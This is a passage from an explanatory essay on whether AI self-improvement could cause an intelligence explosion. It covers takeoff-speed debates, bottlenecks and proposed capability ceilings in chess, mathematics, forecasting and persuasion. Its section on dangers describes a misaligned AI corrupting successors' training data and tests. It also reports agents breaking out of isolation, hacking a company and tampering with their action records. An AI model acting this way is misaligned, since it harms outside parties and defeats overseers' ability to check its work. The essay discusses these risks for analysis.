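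The timing also depends on more than the returns to research. If λ and β were both half as large, λ/β would be the same, but reaching the tenfold pace would take about 32 months instead of 17. A λ of 1.40 is also surprisingly high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas Ord's version of the model assumes that λ is at most 1. Solomonoff expected machines to have this advantage because the parts of one large machine could share ideas far more fully than two scientists can, but that doesn't explain the estimates Chan and colleagues use, which come from human researchers.

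On the other hand, the scenario leaves out the jump in labour at the start. Its first doubling takes as long as a doubling does today, even though millions of AI researchers would by then have replaced thousands of human researchers. It also leaves out any shortage of compute or data, which would slow progress, and nobody knows which omission matters more.

Chan and colleagues describe the evidence as preliminary, sometimes mixed and in some cases indirect. They list several doubts of their own:

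- The estimates of returns come from years when compute was growing quickly, so they may give software the credit for gains that really depended on bigger computers.
- If experiments need proportionally more compute as AI systems grow, the limited data available suggest that software alone could not drive an explosion.
- Training a leading model can take three months or more, and it is unclear how far developers can shorten this.
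- Researchers have little evidence about which tasks will be hard to automate, or how much those tasks would slow everything else.
- Economists have tested this kind of model on growth of a few percent a year, which is far slower than an intelligence explosion.

They also accept that AI's productivity gains had not yet reached the level needed to start an explosion, though they thought newer systems were probably getting close. Press coverage was less careful. In *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, Olson (2026) wrote for Axios that self-improving models "will create" one, then added that the authors considered it far from certain.

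### Why a runaway loop would be dangerous

Good wanted people to build an ultraintelligent machine soon, because he believed human survival depended on it. He said it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Later writers often leave out this condition, as Chalmers does when he quotes the sentence. Runaway self-improvement would make the condition harder to meet.

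One danger is that safety work would fall behind. Ord expects self-improvement to speed up the activities that create risk more than those that reduce it, such as safety research, careful discussion inside companies and society's efforts to understand the technology. Chan and colleagues give the example of viruses and vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each patient.

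AI systems could also speed up safety research, and Chan and colleagues think defenders might keep pace in mostly digital fields such as cybersecurity. Faster safety research helps only if people can trust the AI systems doing it. It also does little to speed up decisions that have to involve courts, elections or negotiations between governments.

A second danger is that a misaligned system, one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, could corrupt its successors. An AI system that does AI research may write both the training data for the next system and the tests meant to reveal that next system's faults. If misaligned, it could slant the data to pass on its own goals and weaken the tests so that nobody notices. The next system could do the same. Developers would have to catch this before the corrupted system took over the research, because afterwards they would be relying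 on it to find the problem.

Chan and colleagues describe a 2026 incident that makes part of this story more believable. OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on about 1,200 AI agents that were supposedly isolated from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. They didn't corrupt a successor model, but a system that tampers with its own records could also mislead the people who check its work on the next model.

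Society would also lose the chance to learn from systems of intermediate ability. People usually discover a technology's problems by using it, and fix them before a more powerful version arrives. If progress were ten times faster than it is now, a company that released a new model every six months would put five years of progress at today's pace into each release. A model that could help a few criminals commit fraud might have prompted better defences, but its successor might already be able to help them attack a power grid. Developers could reduce this danger by releasing models more often or by pausing between generations, though competition would discourage them from pausing.

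Finally, the leader's advantage could grow. Imagine two developers on the same path, one of them a year ahead, with a first doubling that takes 12 months as in the table above. When the second developer starts, the leader's AI is twice as efficient. By the time the leader has made its 32-fold gain, the gap depends on the growth exponent:

| Growth exponent | Leader's advantage at the start | After the leader's 32-fold gain |
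|---|---|---|
| p = 1.5 | 2 times | 7 times |
| p = 1 | 2 times | 2 times |
| p = 0.8 | 2 times | 1.5 times |

A fixed lead in time therefore becomes a growing lead in capability only if p is above 1. The calculation assumes that the second developer can't copy the leader's methods, and Chan and colleagues think the spread of technology could help preserve a balance of power. If it didn't, a company or state that was a few months ahead might be able to overpower its rivals, for example through cyberattacks. Even the prospect of this could be dangerous, because a rival that expects to fall hopelessly behind has a reason to attack first.

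## The case that self-improvement will slow or stall

Skeptics of runaway self-improvement disagree about what will happen instead. Some expect the gains to shrink as improvements get harder to find, so that no intelligence explosion occurs. Others expect AI to transform the world, but gradually, after years of visible effects on the economy. A third group accepts that AI could improve faster and faster, and denies only that its growth could become infinite.

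Writers often conflate these views, although evidence for one may not support another. For example, a proof that capability can't become infinite is no reason to expect a gradual takeoff, since an AI system that became a million times more efficient in a year would still have finite capability.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on lone projects

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a blog for about a month over whether one AI project could race ahead of the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their posts. "Foom" was their word for a very sudden takeoff.

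Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that plans to improve a set of tools, use them to make even better ones, and keep the results to itself until it can take over most industries. The nearest real example he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build tools for building better tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart was right about much of what computers would do, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are rarely enough, because most tools also need "thousands of small insights" that a large community of builders and users gathers over time.

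Hanson applied this to AI by separating a system's architecture, meaning its most important and least modular features, from its content, the many smaller parts it accumulates. If AI improves mainly by adding content, and developers buy parts from one another and copy one another's ideas, the whole industry might grow very quickly without any project getting far ahead. A project could get far ahead through architecture alone only if it found many deep insights in quick succession. Hanson calculated that twenty insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would multiply it by about a million. He thought this was far too little to take over the world, which he guessed would need a gain of more than twenty orders of magnitude.

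Yudkowsky thought the AI would need much less. He expected that some years of work would bring an AI system to a critical point, and that it would then improve by two to six orders of magnitude before it could develop molecular nanotechnology, and keep improving after that. Hanson's twenty insights would cover even the upper end of that range. But the comparison is rough, because Hanson was measuring something like economic output and Yudkowsky didn't say exactly what he was measuring.

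Yudkowsky's main reply was that Engelbart's team is a poor guide to self-improving AI. Better tools and scientific methods had helped people think, but their brains stayed the same, whereas an AI system that redesigned itself would change the thing that does the improving. Hanson answered that the ability to rewrite oneself doesn't bring the wisdom to do it well. Yudkowsky pointed to the effort that human scientists waste on false leads and silly ideas, and guessed that a mind without such flaws could do the thinking a thousand times faster. Hanson replied that he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car.

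Hanson's historical examples are stronger evidence that most self-improvement loops fizzle than that all of them do. He described sets of tools that improve one another as "storms" that usually run out quickly, but allowed that up to three in human history had permanently changed the growth rate of the world economy. He expected something similar within the next century, with growth becoming 100 to 1,000 times faster over several years. He doubted, however, that one project would take over the world.

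The two were also closer on timing than the word "foom" suggests. Yudkowsky said his core argument would still hold if takeoff took two years instead of a week. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the rest of the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought a project could stay secret for two years, though it would be difficult.

Modern language models give each of them some support. The models get much of their ability from enormous quantities of text, which fits Hanson's emphasis on content. But they learn from it through one general training method, and a few companies make the best models, so the industry looks little like the large market in modular parts that he imagined.

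### Christiano's slow takeoff

In a 2018 essay, Paul Christiano proposed defining a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, while at a more familiar rate of 3% a year it takes about 23 years to double. Even a slow takeoff would therefore mean an economy growing roughly six times as fast as normal.

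Much of what Christiano calls a slow takeoff would be moderate by Bostrom's definitions. According to AI Impacts, a research group, Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if months or years, and fast if minutes to days.

World output has rarely grown in a way that would fail a test like Christiano's. AI Impacts looked for times when output doubled over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and, most likely, another between 10,000 and 4000 BC. The Industrial Revolution therefore counts as slow by this standard. However, estimates of prehistoric output are very rough, and two or three major changes in growth are a small sample.

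Christiano argued that a somewhat worse version of a technology is easier to build than the best one, so somewhat worse AI will come first. He expected that AI to have almost as great an effect as the best AI, so the economy would already be growing very quickly when the most powerful systems arrived. He applied the same reasoning to self-improvement, since an AI system that improves itself slowly should come before one that does it quickly. The biggest exception he could find in the history of technology was nuclear weapons.

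A takeoff can pass his test and still leave little time to react. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives the example of AI that can do everything people do and whose output triples every year. If human output stays at 100 units, the economy grows like this:

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 101 | |
| 1 | 4 | 104 | 3% |
| 2 | 11 | 111 | 7% |
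| 3 | 33 | 133 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Output almost doubles over the first four years, and a little growth in human output would complete the doubling. This is therefore a slow takeoff, even though AI output rises from about 1% of human output to three times it in five years. Two years before AI matches people, the economy is growing by only 7% a year.

According to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an article on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Tom Davidson similarly predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. He expected significantly superhuman AI within another year. The article compares this progress to the side of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep.

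In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky rejected the second step of Christiano's argument. He agreed that weaker systems would come first but thought they might have very little effect. He argued that an AI system would have good reason to behave well if it could hide 95% of what it was doing from its operators, but could act against them if it could hide everything. He also doubted that better AI would quickly raise output. He said that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day and that most of the delay came from bureaucracy, so a system that designed one in an hour would save almost no time.

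Christiano and Yudkowsky also drew opposite lessons from chimpanzees. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours but no science or industry, so a small change in an AI system's design might also make an enormous difference. Christiano considered this the best argument for a fast takeoff, but a weak one, because evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas companies will try to make every AI system useful. Yudkowsky replied that evolution didn't select humans for nuclear engineering either. It selected human brains for tasks such as making handaxes and outwitting other people, and those brains turned out general enough to design a nuclear plant. His reply shows that one small change in a mind's design can have very broad effects, but not how likely AI developers are to find such a change before weaker systems have transformed the economy.

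Christiano's test can also misrepresent AI progress, because output depends on how quickly people adopt a technology. Suppose AI improves steadily for five years but regulations and habits keep most of it out of use, and AI systems then become capable enough to get around those obstacles. World output might go from ordinary growth to a one-year doubling. The takeoff would be fast by Christiano's definition even though AI capability never jumped suddenly. Christiano has put the chance of a fast takeoff, by this definition, at about 30%.

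### Does more effort keep paying off?

Hanson and Christiano both expect AI to speed up growth enormously. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, was much more sceptical. In his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, he argued that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture as well as a brain. A child who grows up without language or other people never acquires most human abilities, and an adult's problem-solving draws heavily on books, tools and colleagues. If he is right, a better artificial brain in the same surroundings might gain very little.

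One reply is that intelligence doesn't depend only on environment. A chimpanzee raised in a human home has much the same environment as a child, but never learns algebra. AI systems can also use the environment people have built, including books, software and laboratories, and large numbers of them could form their own culture. Chollet's argument is strongest against the idea that an isolated machine could reach superintelligence just by thinking.

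Chollet also argued that self-improving systems already exist and don't explode. Science is an example, because discoveries lead to better instruments and methods, which lead to more discoveries. The number of scientists and the resources they use have grown exponentially, yet in his judgement the rate of important discoveries has stayed roughly constant.

Rising research requirements would be a serious problem for runaway self-improvement if they applied to AI. Suppose each step of progress takes twice as much research as the last, and AI supplies one unit of research labour at step 1, two at step 2, and so on. If the first step takes one year, the next five would take 1, 1.3, 2, 3.2 and 5.3 years. Progress would slow even though each generation of AI was better at research than the one before.

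The result depends heavily on what a "step" means. If each step instead doubled the amount of research labour, the extra labour would exactly offset the growing difficulty, and every step would take one year. We can't tell which case applies by counting important discoveries, because nobody knows how much each discovery adds to the ability to make the next.

*Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), by the philosopher David Thorstad, challenges the growth premise, which holds that intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate for long enough to leave people far behind. Thorstad considers this an extraordinary claim for which supporters of an intelligence explosion have given very little evidence. He also argues that good ideas get harder to find. For example, the semiconductor industry needs about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s to keep doubling the density of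 its chips. His other reasons for doubt are that bottlenecks can hold up a whole process, hardware faces physical limits, and exponential growth in computing power often brings only linear gains in performance.

The growth model in the previous section already allows for ideas getting harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues agree that, in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress takes ever more research effort. The question is whether AI could supply that effort fast enough. Chip density doubled roughly every two years for about forty years, a gain of about a millionfold. If 18 times as much research produced this gain, each extra 1% of effort brought almost 5% more density, a very high return. That figure overstates the return to research, because chipmakers also spent far more on factories and equipment. Still, an 18-fold rise in effort is not in itself evidence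 that self-improvement would stall.

Thorstad's call for better evidence is more convincing, though it counts much more against confidently predicting an intelligence explosion than against taking precautions.

Some critics say the evidence already points against an intelligence explosion. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) wrote that no AI system had shown sustained, autonomous self-improvement in the sixty years since Good's paper, and that experiments had produced modest gains that levelled off after a cycle or two. He also calculated that annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 percentage points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while annual spending on AI rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion.

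These numbers are weak evidence of diminishing returns because nobody can score more than 100% on MMLU, so gains have to shrink as scores approach the top. El Louadi's other chart, which shows smooth progress with no sign of acceleration, is even weaker evidence. He made its main line by putting the growth in training compute into a formula that assumes smooth progress, so the line couldn't have shown a sudden acceleration even if one had happened. The long wait since 1965 is also weak evidence, because Good's argument begins with a machine that designs machines better than people do, and no such machine existed during those sixty years.

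### Bottlenecks

AI research needs both labour and compute. Researchers have to think of ideas, but they also have to run experiments to find out which ones work. Suppose progress is the harmonic mean of the two:

progress = 2 / (1/L + 1/E)

where L is research labour and E is the compute available for experiments. Both start at 1, so progress also starts at 1. If labour rises tenfold and compute stays the same, progress becomes 2 / (0.1 + 1), or about 1.82. Ten times the labour therefore raises progress by only 82%.

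| Research labour | Progress |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 1.98 |
| Unlimited | 2 |

If a researcher spends one day planning each experiment and one day waiting for the result, planning ten times as fast cuts the two-day cycle to 1.1 days. Planning instantly would cut it to one day, and extra intelligence could then shorten it further only by shortening the wait.

How much extra labour can speed up research depends on how much of the research cycle is already spent waiting for experiments. If that share is nine tenths, even unlimited labour could make research only 11% faster. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on experiments and other work outside the final training of its released models. This suggests that experiments matter a great deal, although the estimate measures compute rather than researchers'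 time.

The weakest part of the example is its assumption that the supply of compute is fixed. Better researchers might choose more informative experiments or get the same answer from smaller ones. More efficient algorithms also let the same chips run more experiments. If both labour and the effective supply of experiments rose tenfold, progress would rise tenfold too. But larger AI systems may need larger experiments, which would use up some or all of the gain. Economists haven't settled how easily extra labour can make up for scarce compute.

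Human judgement could be another bottleneck. If AI did everything except choose which research directions to pursue, that human choice would take up a growing share of the project's time. Data might also run short, although Cunningham and colleagues cite research suggesting that most improvements to algorithms also make them use data more efficiently. Companies could sustain progress by spending AI revenue on more chips and data, but this would probably be slower than improving software.

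Experiments outside computers are harder to speed up. In Luuk's simulations of an investigator choosing which hypotheses to test, increasing intelligence from 0.9 to the maximum of 1 made the work only 2% to 12% faster. The gain is small partly because, on his scale, an investigator at 0.9 already picks the best hypothesis at least 90% of the time. But the simulations illustrate how later improvements in intelligence could matter much less than earlier ones if tests take a fixed amount of time.

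### Temporary growth spurts

AI may help with some parts of AI development far more than others. Cunningham and colleagues show that this can produce a "growth spurt", in which progress speeds up and then stalls. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each take 50 hours, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI halves the time for that process every month, the total falls from 100 hours to 75, then 62.5, then about 56. Training gets 33% faster in the first month, 20% faster in the second and 11% faster in the third. Training can never take less than 50 hours, however good AI becomes at the process it can improve.

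A single process can also reach a limit on how far it can improve, like the low-level code mentioned earlier that can at most double its speed. If AI research began with many routines like this, early gains could be impressive but poor evidence of what would follow. Hanson's storms of mutual improvement could have ended in a similar way, as each set of tools ran out of easy gains.

One growth spurt could be followed by another. AI might learn to improve the other 50-hour process, or a new kind of model might make both processes unnecessary. Enough spurts in succession could look like continuous acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking an answer takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster, and less where it takes many, such as designing a new architecture. If so, continued self-improvement could depend on whether AI gets better at the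 second kind of work before the gains from the first run out.

AI systems might also become much better at AI research without improving equally at other work, which Cunningham and colleagues call a narrow acceleration. A model could become very good at optimising algorithms, where feedback is quick and reliable, but improve less at running a business because it lacks data. Even so, progress would probably spread to some other tasks with easily checked answers, including mathematics and much of programming.

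### Growth that never reaches infinity

The simplest growth equations treat improvement as continuous, as if every tiny gain immediately helped to produce the next. In practice, developers have to design, train and test a new system before it can contribute. Ord shows that this delay, the generation time, makes singular growth much harder.

He proves that capability reaches infinity at a finite date exactly when generation times shrink fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period, and the gains eventually carry capability past every finite level. If only finitely many generations can happen before a given date, and each adds a finite amount, capability on that date is finite.

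Even if the time per round of self-improvement approaches zero, infinitely many rounds may not fit into a finite period. Rounds that take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on have a total that grows without limit, whereas rounds that take 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on all fit into two years. When infinitely many rounds do fit, capability can grow without limit in that period even if the gains are small and shrink from one round to the next, provided their total has no upper limit.

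The series that Ord credits to Solomonoff, in which each doubling of speed takes half as long as the last, meets both conditions. But suppose no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because engineers need that long to make and install new chips:

| Years since the start | Speed with no minimum | Speed with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 |
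| 3.75 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | Infinite | 32 |
| 5 | | 512 |
| 6 | | 8,192 |

The two columns are identical until three months before the supposed singularity. After that, speed in the column with the minimum doubles every three months, so it grows 16-fold a year but never becomes infinite.

In this example, growth becomes exponential once the doublings stop getting shorter. But growth can still be faster than exponential with a minimum generation time, because each round could bring a larger percentage gain than the last. Ord gives the example of an AI measure that rises by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the pattern continued for a year, the measure would rise about 310-fold. It would keep accelerating after that but would still be finite on every date.

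A minimum training time could still make a large difference. In the main scenario of the September 2026 white paper by Chan and colleagues, the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months and the eighth takes about three weeks. If every doubling needed a new training run of at least three months, all eight and a half doublings would take about 27 months instead of 17, and progress at the end would be 1.5 times as fast as now instead of ten times as fast. Developers could avoid some of this delay if one training run brought several doublings, or if they could improve a model without retraining it from scratch.

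Ord expects each round of self-improvement to need some minimum amount of time because the larger improvements are slow to make. Replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips can take decades, and better ways to train a model take months to develop. An AI system can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but the gains from doing only that would probably run out quickly.

He therefore thinks an intelligence explosion could plausibly pass through several phases. Progress would start exponential at the pace of human research, then become faster than exponential as AI shortened the generation time. Once that time could shrink no further, progress would be exponential again, but at a much higher rate, until capability levelled off near a ceiling.

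## Have the proposed ceilings held so far?

Ord's last phase, in which capability levels off, requires a ceiling, and nobody has identified one. But people have proposed ceilings for AI since the 1960s, and some of their claims were specific enough to check.

### Chess and Go

In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote a paper criticizing AI for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. He argued that strong chess players, instead of counting out thousands of moves, sense which part of the board matters and think mainly about that. He saw no way for a program that followed explicit rules to do the same. Two years later a program called Mac Hack beat Dreyfus at chess. He answered that he had only described how badly existing programs played. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, while examining about 200 million positions a second.

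Dreyfus may well have been right about how people play chess. But Deep Blue won without anything like a master's feel for the board, so it was wrong to infer from his account that a machine would need one.

Go has far more possible moves than chess, which makes pure calculation much less useful. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told The New York Times that a computer might need a hundred years or more to beat people at it. In March 2016, 19 years later, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. It used neural networks to pick out promising moves, a task Dreyfus had attributed to intuition.

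People rarely stated the second ceiling in Go, which was that centuries of study had brought the best human play close to perfect. Slate Star Codex quotes the champion Ke Jie, who said computers had shown that "humans are completely wrong" and that nobody had touched even the edge of the truth about the game. Another master said he would have "slapped" a student for playing a strategy that AlphaGo won with. These players had excellent feedback, since every game has a winner, and they still misjudged how much better it was possible to play. Experts in fields with worse feedback have even less reason to trust their sense of being near a limit.

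### The "wall" of 2022 to 2024

In March 2022 the psychologist Gary Marcus argued in an essay, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", that making neural networks bigger would not make them reason reliably, and that researchers would have to combine them with older methods that manipulate symbols. In November 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text, had levelled off.

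AI as a whole did not level off. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked his own and other people's forecasts. In March 2025 he expected four sources of progress to keep working through 2028: pretraining, reinforcement learning, extra computing time for each question, and software that lets models act as agents. All four were still working in October 2026. He also forecast that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

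The people who predicted a wall can partly defend their predictions. Sutskever was talking about pretraining, and the other three items on Todd's list are ways to improve an AI system without more pretraining. Pretraining may have a practical ceiling that developers avoided by using these other methods. Marcus could make a similar defence, because a model that writes and runs its own programs is partly the hybrid he asked for. These defences work for the narrow claims, but not for the conclusion many readers drew from them, that progress was about to stall.

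### Original mathematics

A ceiling seemed more likely to hold in new mathematics, since a model that had learned from existing proofs might only be able to rearrange them. According to Todd, a survey in December 2024 asked over 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. The median answer was about 2054. Todd put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027, partly because he suspected that having a new idea was much harder than solving hard problems with known answers. When Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted rapid progress in mathematics in July 2025, Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

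On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 new results. Aaronson (2026) wrote the next day that some came with certificates from Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof written as code, and that people had so far understood almost none of the proofs. At least four other famous problems were solved in November.

The first was a conjecture that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009 about polynomials of degree d whose variables are all 0 or 1 and whose values stay between 0 and 1. It says that if the value of such a polynomial varies by more than a trivial amount, at least one variable must have a substantial influence on it, and the minimum influence depends on d but not on the number of variables. This implies that, on most inputs, a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions with vastly fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture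 proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that an AI system proved the conjecture, that the proof has a Lean certificate, and that human experts have worked through it.

The second was the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. It is the conjecture that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that this gives the tightest possible bound on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. Mathematicians had long known that every such zero lies within 1/2 of the line, and *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) mentions that AI had already narrowed this to 3/8. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a full proof he had found with Claude, in 17.4 million lines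 of Lean code.

Nobody could read that much code, so the Lean community checked the proof in other ways. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

- Experts had vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same output.
- Two separate tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
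- Several independent checkers accepted the proof. Two of them come with proofs of their own that they can never accept a false one.

The third result, VP ≠ VNP, is that computing the permanent of an n-by-n matrix takes more additions and multiplications than any fixed power of n, whereas computing the determinant, a very similar sum, doesn't. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs on the same day, 23 November, both with Lean versions. Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent takes at least n raised to a power that grows like the cube root of log n, while in OpenAI's proof the power grows like the fourth root of log n. Both bounds eventually pass any fixed power of n, but very slowly. The best known method takes about 2^n steps, so the number of operations actually needed is still far from known.

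The fourth, a day later, was OpenAI's 9/4 result for matrix multiplication. Aaronson had never expected proving that the exponent is above 2 to be much easier than settling P versus NP.

These proofs are very strong evidence that AI can do more than rearrange existing mathematics. They are weaker evidence about what AI can do alone, because Alpöge is an expert in the field and it is unclear from his note how much his guidance mattered. Mathematics also has a great advantage over most other work, because a computer can check with certainty whether an answer is right.

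### Forecasting

Predictions about politics are much harder to check quickly. Forecasting is one of two areas where Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to be near the limit already. Researchers have tested this mainly by comparing AI with superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting world events.

*ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a regularly updated set of 1,000 questions about events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have seen the answers. On a random sample of 200 questions, expert forecasters beat the best language model (p < 0.001). The test uses the squared-error score described earlier, in which lower is better and always answering 50% gets 0.25. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports scores of 0.101 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and 0.081 for superforecasters. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap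 on Human Superforecasters* reports that the gap has narrowed to 0.017.

By July 2026 the gap between AI systems and superforecasters was too small to measure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* ranks a system from the company Cassi AI first among the AI entrants, with a p-value of 0.41 for its difference from superforecasters. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values of about 0.15. A high p-value means only that the test didn't detect a difference, and the institute says its results fit parity better than an AI lead.

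The human forecasts in the comparison are also old. Superforecasters last answered the benchmark's questions in 2024, and the institute extrapolates from those answers. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that they worked mostly alone, although teams do better, and rarely updated their answers. This matters because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about trained people, particularly teams. Good Judgment also suspects that some AI systems copy the prediction-market prices they can see. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

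In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined the suspicion about copying by comparing 527 entrants' forecasts with the market prices they had received. None reliably beat the prices once he allowed for the number of tests. The superforecasters didn't either, though they and Cassi AI's system came closest. So a forecaster could have matched the best humans and machines on these questions by repeating the market price.

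Live tournaments avoid the problem of old human forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus. A negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score per question | Statistically clear win for professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
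| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The latest gap is tiny (p = 0.935), though four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. The earlier rows show the risk of declaring a ceiling too soon. In mid-2025 the bots had lost ground for two quarters running, and a sceptic could reasonably have said they had peaked.

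A bot also led a separate contest, the Summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, on 20 August. De Neufville wrote a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) he says he now thinks they are close. He works with an AI forecasting company, though, and compares such contests to exhibition matches. He also notes that the bots still can't open some web pages and sometimes misapply probability, which suggests they have room to improve.

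AI has caught up with the best individual forecasters on ordinary questions but hasn't measurably passed them. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI did significantly worse about a year earlier on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. The experts he spoke to thought it still trailed top superforecasters on these questions.

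Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, but AI would also be level with people at this point if it were on its way to surpassing them. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* proposes waiting to see whether AI levels off at the top human level or keeps improving, and expects a decisive answer within two years. The Forecasting Research Institute found that models were improving by about 0.016 points a year. At that pace, a year after drawing level, AI would lead superforecasters by nearly as much as they once led GPT-4.5. If AI stalled instead, the reason might be that elections and wars are partly random, in which case the stall would tell us little about other skills.

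AI that only matches human performance can still matter. In the Astral Codex Ten article, an AI system produces a forecast close to a human superforecaster's in five minutes for $8, while a human team could take weeks and cost thousands of dollars.

### Persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor's other prediction, that AI won't be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, is harder to test. Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues came fairly close to testing it in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025). In their experiment with 1,242 participants, some took a quiz that paid them for correct answers while a chat partner tried to steer them towards a right or wrong answer. The partner was either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who could earn a bonus by succeeding. Quiz takers went along with the AI about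 68% of the time and with the person about 60%.

That lead is real, but it was over motivated amateurs, and the quiz takers could lose only small sums. A professional negotiator or an experienced fraudster might have done better than either.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger experiments, in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. A conversation moved opinions by about 9 points on a 100-point scale on average, and by about 16 in the most persuasive set-up. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, so ordinary models were well below any ceiling. But the more persuasive versions also made more false claims. The experiments did not compare the models with human persuaders, and participants had nothing at stake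 when they changed a survey answer, which is the weakness Narayanan and Kapoor complain about. Neither study can confirm or refute their prediction, and both used models that are now far out of date.

### Predictions that came late or not at all

People have also overestimated how fast AI would advance. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, includes Herbert Simon and Allen Newell's 1958 forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

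AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts four misses among the five recent forecasts it treats as settled. Dario Amodei expected AI to write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk expected it to be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and Sam Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The number of American radiologists grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023.

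Employment is a poor measure of whether software reads scans better than a doctor, so that grade is debatable. The site is also anonymous, uses AI models to do some of the grading, and picks the "loudest" predictions, which are probably the least careful. The one success was Yudkowsky's side of a bet with Christiano that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

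Two broader reviews found smaller errors. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI reaching superintelligence within about two years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised the figure to about 75%. Todd found that superforecasters and AI researchers had mostly expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders had expected progress to be a little faster than it was. Advances that company leaders promised in six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

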